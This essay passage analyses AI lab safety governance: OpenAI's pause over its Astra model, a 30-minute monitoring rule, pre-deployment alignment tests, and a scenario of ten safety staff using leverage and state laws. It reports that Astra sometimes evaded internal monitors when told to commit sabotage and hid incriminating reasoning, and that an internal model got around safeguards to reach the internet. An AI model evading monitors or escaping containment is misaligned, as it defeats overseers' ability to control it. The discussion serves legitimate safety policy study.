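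On 7 August, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out a danger, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Acting on that basis helps the people running the tests, because they only have to show that a dangerous ability is plausible. Anyone who wants to carry on as before has to show that the model doesn't have it.

However, OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the new requirements. This was arguably consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was specifying them as it went along. When it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. It therefore never publicly gave Astra a definite Critical rating while saying that the safeguards were inadequate.

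### The 30-minute rule

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored its AI agents mainly in the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring system it described on 18 August covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, such as a program that runs code. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended the system to every use of Astra with tools.

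Small classifiers check signals inside the model at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

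In the worst case, then, a model might continue for about an hour after the system first detected something. OpenAI also doesn't explain who decides if a researcher is convinced that an alert is false but a security engineer isn't, or who may restart the work afterwards.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a run needs. A run that uses 1,000 chip-hours would need about 200 more for the monitor, so the same chips could do about 17% less of this work. Anthropic's researchers considered a similar overhead, 24%, a barrier to using their first misuse classifiers in products. OpenAI accepted the 20% overhead after a break-in that had already been expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

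A research group that finds the monitor too expensive can avoid it by using a less capable model or giving the model no tools. Either choice also makes a break-out less likely, so these substitutes are fairly harmless. Persuading management to narrow the definition of a monitored run would cause more trouble.

### Why stopping by default matters

Staff with a right to object have to persuade someone while the work continues, and if the evidence is unclear, nothing changes. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was in that position in April 2025, when its members felt that a version of GPT-4o was off and the company released it anyway. Under the 30-minute rule, unclear evidence is a reason to stop, and the people who want the run to continue have to provide the proof.

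Suppose, as a made-up example, that the monitor pages staff 100 times in a year and 10 of the alerts are real. Within half an hour, staff can prove that 60 are false and 5 are real, but they can't settle the other 35, which include the remaining 5 real ones. If staff needed proof of danger to stop a run, they would stop 5 runs and miss half of the real problems. If they instead needed proof that an alert was false to let a run continue, they would stop all 10 runs with real problems, along with 30 harmless ones.

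The monitor's operators gain power from those 35 unsettled cases. A researcher who wants to resume an interrupted run has to bring evidence to the operators, who understand the alert best, and the researcher loses time while the run is stopped. The operators don't have to wake an executive or win an argument about the schedule. They also influence which alerts count as highest priority.

Those 30 needless interruptions are also the main threat to the rule. Researchers who lose a night's work to a false alarm will ask for a less sensitive monitor, and staff who have cleared twenty false alarms may clear the next one too quickly. OpenAI pages research staff along with the others, which helps because researchers can often tell at once whether the behaviour is normal. But it also means that some of the people deciding whether to stop the run want it to continue.

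The rule works only if the monitor detects something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

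The power to pause a training run is also much smaller than the power to delay a launch. A pause might last an afternoon, and most runs could probably resume from a saved copy. Safety staff still need a decision from OpenAI's leaders to hold a model back for weeks.

OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers who use Astra with tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the system may ask the user to review the action before continuing, but in software that other companies have built Astra into, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so it accepted some disruption to paying customers to keep the same default.

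By November, OpenAI's researchers were training models in environments without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's new safeguards. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, work stops automatically, without waiting for a person. For research work, staff can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

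### A test before internal use

OpenAI's second new rule is that an Astra model must pass alignment evaluations before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended and stays within its permissions. OpenAI also restricts use of such a model for a period before making it available more broadly inside the company.

This partly addresses a concern of Anthropic's critics, the use of unreleased models to build better ones. It also gives the people who run the alignment tests leverage over another group, researchers and engineers, who want the newest model because it speeds up their work and can't get it anywhere else.

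OpenAI hasn't made clear what score a model needs, how long the restricted period lasts or who can waive either requirement. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are demanding or whether every model passes them. The tests appear to have continued after the emergency, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed alignment testing as part of internal deployment in November.

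### A forced delay, or fast safety work?

On one reading, a test result stopped work that OpenAI's product and research teams wanted. The company paused training on models it meant to sell, and on 18 August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

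The other reading is that safety staff worked fast enough for OpenAI to launch within a month. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can measure the delay. Astra was two weeks late if the planned date was 20 August, but the safety work may have caused almost no delay if OpenAI had planned to launch in early September.

The dates also weaken the case that the test result caused all of the delays. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later said the pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, and Dalton was already describing a slowdown in the week of the finding. The break-in explains the pause better than the evaluation does. The company told reporters that the new safeguards as a whole were "not a direct reaction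 to Hugging Face specifically", but it didn't deny that the break-in had added urgency.

The evaluation result is more clearly connected to the measures that applied specifically to Astra. OpenAI said the extra monitoring began with the finding. It put Astra under its strictest security controls because the model might be Critical, and it paused Astra work that did not meet those controls. OpenAI had promised in writing to take such a result seriously long before it knew which model would produce it.

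Some of the holds mattered little to the launch because customers weren't waiting for the runs they affected. The larger runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, and some small experimental runs were still on hold when it released the current version. OpenAI also attributed Astra's better behaviour to alignment work that began long before August, including changes to the data in its first stage of training. Mark Chen hoped for this kind of early contribution when he moved the safety teams under research in July. The early work would also explain how OpenAI could be ready in 27 days without cutting corners.

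The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra's reasoning would be easy to monitor, but limited testing time restricted the depth of the institute's analysis, according to OpenAI's system card. The institute couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, which most closely resemble the dangerous situations. Eight testers also complained about too little time in 2025, though the institute's experience doesn't show that OpenAI's own testing was rushed.

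Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who saw the pause as a positive sign. Toner argued that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay, and that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, 27 days could be adequate. But OpenAI wrote the standard for a Critical model while it was trying to meet it, so it's hard to tell whether the work met a fixed standard or the standard ended up matching what the work had achieved.

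There is good evidence that the evaluation changed how OpenAI worked. The evidence that it delayed the release is weaker, though OpenAI acknowledged some delay. The published record does not show how long the company would have waited if the safeguards had still been inadequate in October.

### Who decided

Several senior people spoke for the decision. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president, also announced the pause. None of the August posts identifies who ordered the pause.

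Under the framework, the formal decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated. The Safety Advisory Group should have assessed Astra's abilities and made a recommendation. The framework's fast-track procedure for urgent cases would fit a conclusion reached overnight. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the group recommended the pause, whether the leaders went further than it asked, or whether anyone on the product side objected. It also hasn't said who judged that the large run could restart on 28 August, or whether the board's committee reviewed the release.

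These gaps affect what the case can show about safety teams. The evaluators may have had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, with Altman accepting a finding he couldn't check himself. Or the leaders may have already wanted to slow down after the Hugging Face incident, and the Astra result gave them a reason to cite. Both could be true, and the announcement would have been the same in either case.

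Pressure from employees may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. He is an outsider and was guessing, but the company had just lost several senior safety people, and skilled staff are hard to replace. If he is right, part of the leverage came from the possibility of resignations, which the evaluation might have helped prompt. Freedman also said that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

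Rivals gave OpenAI little encouragement to wait. A few days before the 18 August announcement, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

### After the release

OpenAI slowed down again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The controls announced in August were supposed to isolate risky work from the internet. Either they failed, or OpenAI, which was still introducing them in August, hadn't yet applied them to this model. This time, a model's actions triggered the slowdown, not a test score. Lotz doesn't give the length of the delay or say who ordered it.

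The Preparedness Framework was supposed to govern these decisions, but OpenAI hasn't finished updating it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it declared Astra Critical and released it under the old version. The requirements for ending the halt are therefore scattered across blog posts and a system card, so safety staff who want to hold up the next model have less to point to than if the framework included those requirements.

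In public, its leaders have moved towards making stopping the default. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). This applies the logic of the 30-minute rule to whole training runs and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

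On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, quotes its two principles in a commentary under the same title. One calls for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. The other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each successive capability threshold. Downes called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

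OpenAI did hold back training in August until it had stronger safeguards, so that criticism of the second principle is too harsh. But the word "sufficient" leaves the same gap as the missing Critical standard did. If a company can write the standard after its model has crossed the threshold, its safety staff can show that the model is dangerous and still have no agreed point at which to insist on waiting.

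## Ten safety staff in an indifferent company: a scenario about withholding a tool

OpenAI and Anthropic both had published safety policies, and their chief executives at least wanted to be seen taking them seriously. *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 piece by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, imagines a company where safety staff can count on much less. Ten employees are very worried about misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company is in a great hurry and talks about AI risk now and then, but it doesn't take misalignment seriously.

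Shlegeris wanted to know which safety techniques researchers should prepare for such a company. The scenario also isolates the power of the tool itself, because the ten staff have no strict policy or worried chief executive to back them.

### Tools that nobody will bother to remove

The ten safety staff have little political capital. Shlegeris assumes that the company lets people do whatever work they are willing to do themselves, so nobody stops them from building safety tools. They keep this freedom only as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Their tools therefore have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. The tools also have to be very easy to comply with, because the company will roll back anything that makes other people's work harder.

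The team can still use complicated tools, provided that only the team has to deal with the complexity. For example, the ten could ask engineers to add one line of code that copies an AI agent's actions to a log, then study the log with a system as elaborate as they like. An approval step before each risky action would be simpler to build, but it wouldn't last because everyone would have to wait for it.

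Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague who had helped develop the idea, returned to it that October in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranks plans by how much political will they need. Plan D is a small internal team with limited computing power.

### Friction and computing power

Commenters on the essay doubted that the ten could do even this much. Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that could be done without making anyone's work harder. Even finding out what a system does means bothering the people who run it. Another commenter said that engineers get something barely working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

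Rohin allowed one exception, after-the-fact monitoring of the company's internal use of AI. That would still inconvenience some people, but probably not many, especially if the team also produced analyses that the company found useful.

Several readers also thought the 3% budget was far too generous. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, the ten are 1% of them. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to choose a higher figure argued that managers could justify some of the work, such as monitoring, for reasons besides safety. Rohin would lower the budget to about 0.3%, because a safety team normally uses less computing than other researchers and the company values its work less, but thought the ten could still do useful work.

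One reply pointed out that 3% might be more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* describes a promise of 20% of the computing power the company had secured, for a problem it hoped to solve within four years. Suppose a company had secured 100 units at the time and spread 20 of them over four years, giving the team 5 units a year. If the company now uses 1,000 units a year, 3% is 30. According to the reply, OpenAI didn't keep even its own promise, so a company that cared less would be unlikely to offer more.

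If monitoring added 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI's does, a budget of 3% of the company's computing costs would pay for monitoring about 15% of its computing, and a budget of 0.3% would cover 1.5%. The ten staff would have to monitor only a few dangerous projects or build a much cheaper monitor.

Another commenter suggested safety measures that make the main product more useful, for example by catching jailbreaks. The company would then have a commercial reason to keep the tool, whatever its managers thought of misalignment.

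### Why an easy tool can't delay a launch

A tool that causes little friction survives because nobody gains much by removing it. But such a tool can't delay a launch, because a delay makes someone wait, and that is friction. The ten staff could find something alarming in their log and report it the next morning, but the launch would go ahead unless someone with authority decided otherwise. An approval step would let them hold up the launch, but the company would remove that step the first time they tried to use it.

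A jailbreak filter seems to avoid this problem because a tool can cost little to use and still be hard to give up. A filter that adds 1% to the computing bill is almost free to use, but customers might complain within days if it disappeared. In Emerson's account of dependence, the filter's makers have power because losing it would hurt the company.

However, that works only while the team asks for nothing. Once the ten say that the filter isn't ready for the new model and the launch must wait three weeks, they create more friction than any approval step would. Their leverage then depends on threatening to withhold the filter if the company launches anyway. Shlegeris doesn't propose this, and it fits badly with his advice to tread lightly, but it is the most direct way for the team to delay the launch by using the company's need for them.

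### What the threat requires

Something similar happened at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites run largely by volunteer moderators. In late May 2023, the company told them to stop suspending users they suspected of posting AI-generated answers. Many stopped moderating in protest. DevClass reported that the volunteers behind SmokeDetector, a spam-detection program, also shut it down until the company dropped the policy. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn’t Start the Fire*, studied the strike through 14 interviews and 2,070 messages. We can use their account to check the four conditions that would make the ten staff members' threat work.

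First, withholding the filter works only if the product needs it. One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees said that smaller sites could manage for five days without moderators, but that the queues would fill up immediately on Stack Overflow, the network's largest site. A moderator told DevClass that 15 of the 24 active moderators there were on strike. The company emphasised that only 11% of moderators across the network had stopped some of their work. Both figures could be right, but the first is a better measure of the strikers' leverage. In the scenario, the model would still answer questions without the filter. Embarrassing jailbreaks might reach the newspapers within a week, but people might not notice for months that protection against a rarer danger was missing.

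The company also has to lack a substitute. Stack Exchange had a poor substitute in its own staff and the ordinary users who flag spam. Before the strike, SmokeDetector helped remove most of the spam on one site within five minutes. During the strike, spam often stayed up for half an hour or more across the network, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The sites kept running, and the strike lasted about two months.

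Substitution would be easier for an AI company in one respect, because it owns the filter and can order someone else to switch it back on. The SmokeDetector volunteers could switch off their program because they ran it themselves. In practice, the ten could only stop adapting the filter to the new model. The product group could then use the old version or build its own filter, as Microsoft's product groups run their own safety tests. But if the ten have kept the complications inside the team, as Shlegeris advises, outsiders will find the filter hard to maintain.

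The third condition is that management won't override the objection. The indifferent company has few reasons not to override it, though outside pressure could give it some.

The fourth condition, probably the hardest to meet, is that the ten are willing to carry out the threat. If management launches anyway, they have to let an unprotected product reach the public or be replaced by people who will do the work. Most of them presumably joined a safety team to prevent harm, and their managers know it, so the threat isn't very believable. The volunteers did carry out theirs, but they had no salary to lose, and spam can be deleted later, while instructions for a weapon can't be taken back.

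If the ten lose the confrontation, the company may end up with no safety staff. A commenter on the essay warned that managers might decide that people worried about misalignment cause constant trouble, and so stop hiring them. Shlegeris thinks ten such employees are much better than none, so by his reasoning this would be a serious loss.

The Stack Exchange strike won some concessions. DevClass later reported that the company had agreed to allow the removal of AI-generated content. Wu and colleagues found that the agreement also gave the community a larger role in running the sites, but that several contributors still distrusted the company afterwards and some put their work elsewhere. The strikers had elected representatives, an open letter and thousands of users to appeal to. They also had two months, because the policy they opposed stayed in place and the company could reverse it at any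 time, whereas the ten safety staff would have until launch day.

### How long management would wait

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that each week of delay costs the company *c*. A substitute costs *S*, which includes building it and any losses because it works less well. An override costs *O*, which includes resignations, bad publicity and legal trouble. All three are in millions of dollars. If the filter needs *t* more weeks, waiting costs *c* × *t*, and management will wait only if this is no more than the cheaper of the two alternatives:

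*c* × *t* ≤ min(*S*, *O*), so *t* ≤ min(*S*, *O*) / *c*

| Situation | *S* | *O* | Longest wait if *c* = 10 | Longest wait if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An override is cheap | 30 | 20 | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| An override is expensive | 30 | 80 | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| An override and a substitute are both expensive | 100 | 80 | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |

Making an override four times as expensive would gain the ten staff only one week, because management would switch to a substitute. Raising the cost of the substitute from 30 to 100 would gain them nothing if an override still cost 20. To gain more, they would have to raise both costs, and they have little control over either.

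The results also limit what the ten can ask for. If they ask for three weeks in the first situation, a manager who believes them will override them on the first day, and they will get no extra time. They would do better to ask for two weeks and deliver what they can. If a rival's launch makes waiting twice as bad for the company, every limit halves, so the team has less leverage the more rushed the company is.

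A successful threat can also weaken the next one. In the third situation, management would accept one eight-week delay, which costs 80. But if it expected a second, spending 100 on a replacement that works for both launches would be cheaper than accepting two delays for 160.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the evidence persuades managers to wait, without any threat from the ten staff. Amodei gave Anthropic's testers more time than they had asked for in February 2025, apparently because their warning worried him. Suppose a transcript of a successful attack convinces a manager that launching without the filter carries a 10% chance of an incident costing 500. That adds an expected 50 to the cost of an override, raising it from 20 to 70 in the first situation. The limit then rises to three weeks, or longer if the manager thinks the same attack would beat the substitute.

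Shlegeris gives the ten safety staff a few main tasks, including gathering concrete evidence of risk. A commenter warned that a very irresponsible company might block this research or forbid them to publish it, and might also dismiss similar research from elsewhere.

### What makes an override expensive

A published commitment makes an override riskier for the company because outsiders can compare its conduct with its promise. Managers who break a private rule may face only internal criticism. But a company can also rewrite what it has published, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

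Resignations can harm a company too, although people often leave for mixed reasons. One commenter on the essay counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One of them replied that distrust of the leadership had been a significant factor, but bad safety policies had not. Someone else, who had talked to many people leaving AI companies for safety reasons, replied that most had not criticised their company directly. They had left mainly because they found it unpleasant to work there and expected to do better research elsewhere.

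A quiet departure probably harms a company less than a public one, and an indifferent company might be relieved to lose the ten. The threat would be stronger if the researchers who build the models were also ready to leave. Wu and colleagues use the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that a threat to leave works only if people have somewhere to go. Stack Exchange's contributors could move only to a few much smaller sites, whereas AI researchers can often join a competitor, which makes their threat more believable.

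Two state laws now add legal costs. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The comparison below uses the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

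| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | The company must publish its own and comply with it | The same, described in more detail |
| Important changes to the framework | The company must publish them, with reasons, within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
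| Registration | Not required | A statement to a new state office, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty for breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for safety staff who report the company | Yes | None in the act itself |

Neither law gives safety staff the right to stop a launch. But if a company's framework rules out launching without a tested filter, a chief executive who launches without one is breaking the law as well as the company's promise.

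The fine alone would hardly matter. In the invented example, a $1 million penalty raises the cost of an override from $20 million to $21 million, which gives the ten about 17 more hours. The penalty for a repeat violation in New York would give them about two days. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million, which would have given them a week, to $1 million.

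Exposure could harm the company much more. Under SB 53, employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. The company therefore cannot so easily fire someone who has reported a violation.

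These rules protect people who disclose information, but not an employee who refuses to run a filter. The ten might do better to keep the filter running and withhold their approval instead. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework. If the ten had stated in writing that the filter failed its tests, managers who announced that it had passed would struggle to claim good faith. Customers would keep whatever protection the filter offers, so the ten could carry out this threat in good conscience.

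Each company writes its own framework, which is the weak point. An indifferent company could make its framework vague, or let the chief executive accept any remaining risk, as OpenAI's does, and then an override might not violate anything. It could even change the framework on launch day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

The ten staff may therefore have their best opportunity long before a launch, when the company drafts its framework or carries out the yearly review that both laws require. Because no launch would be waiting, a promise to test the filter against the exact version the company releases would not make anyone's work harder at the time, so it would meet Shlegeris's conditions. It would also make a later override more difficult.
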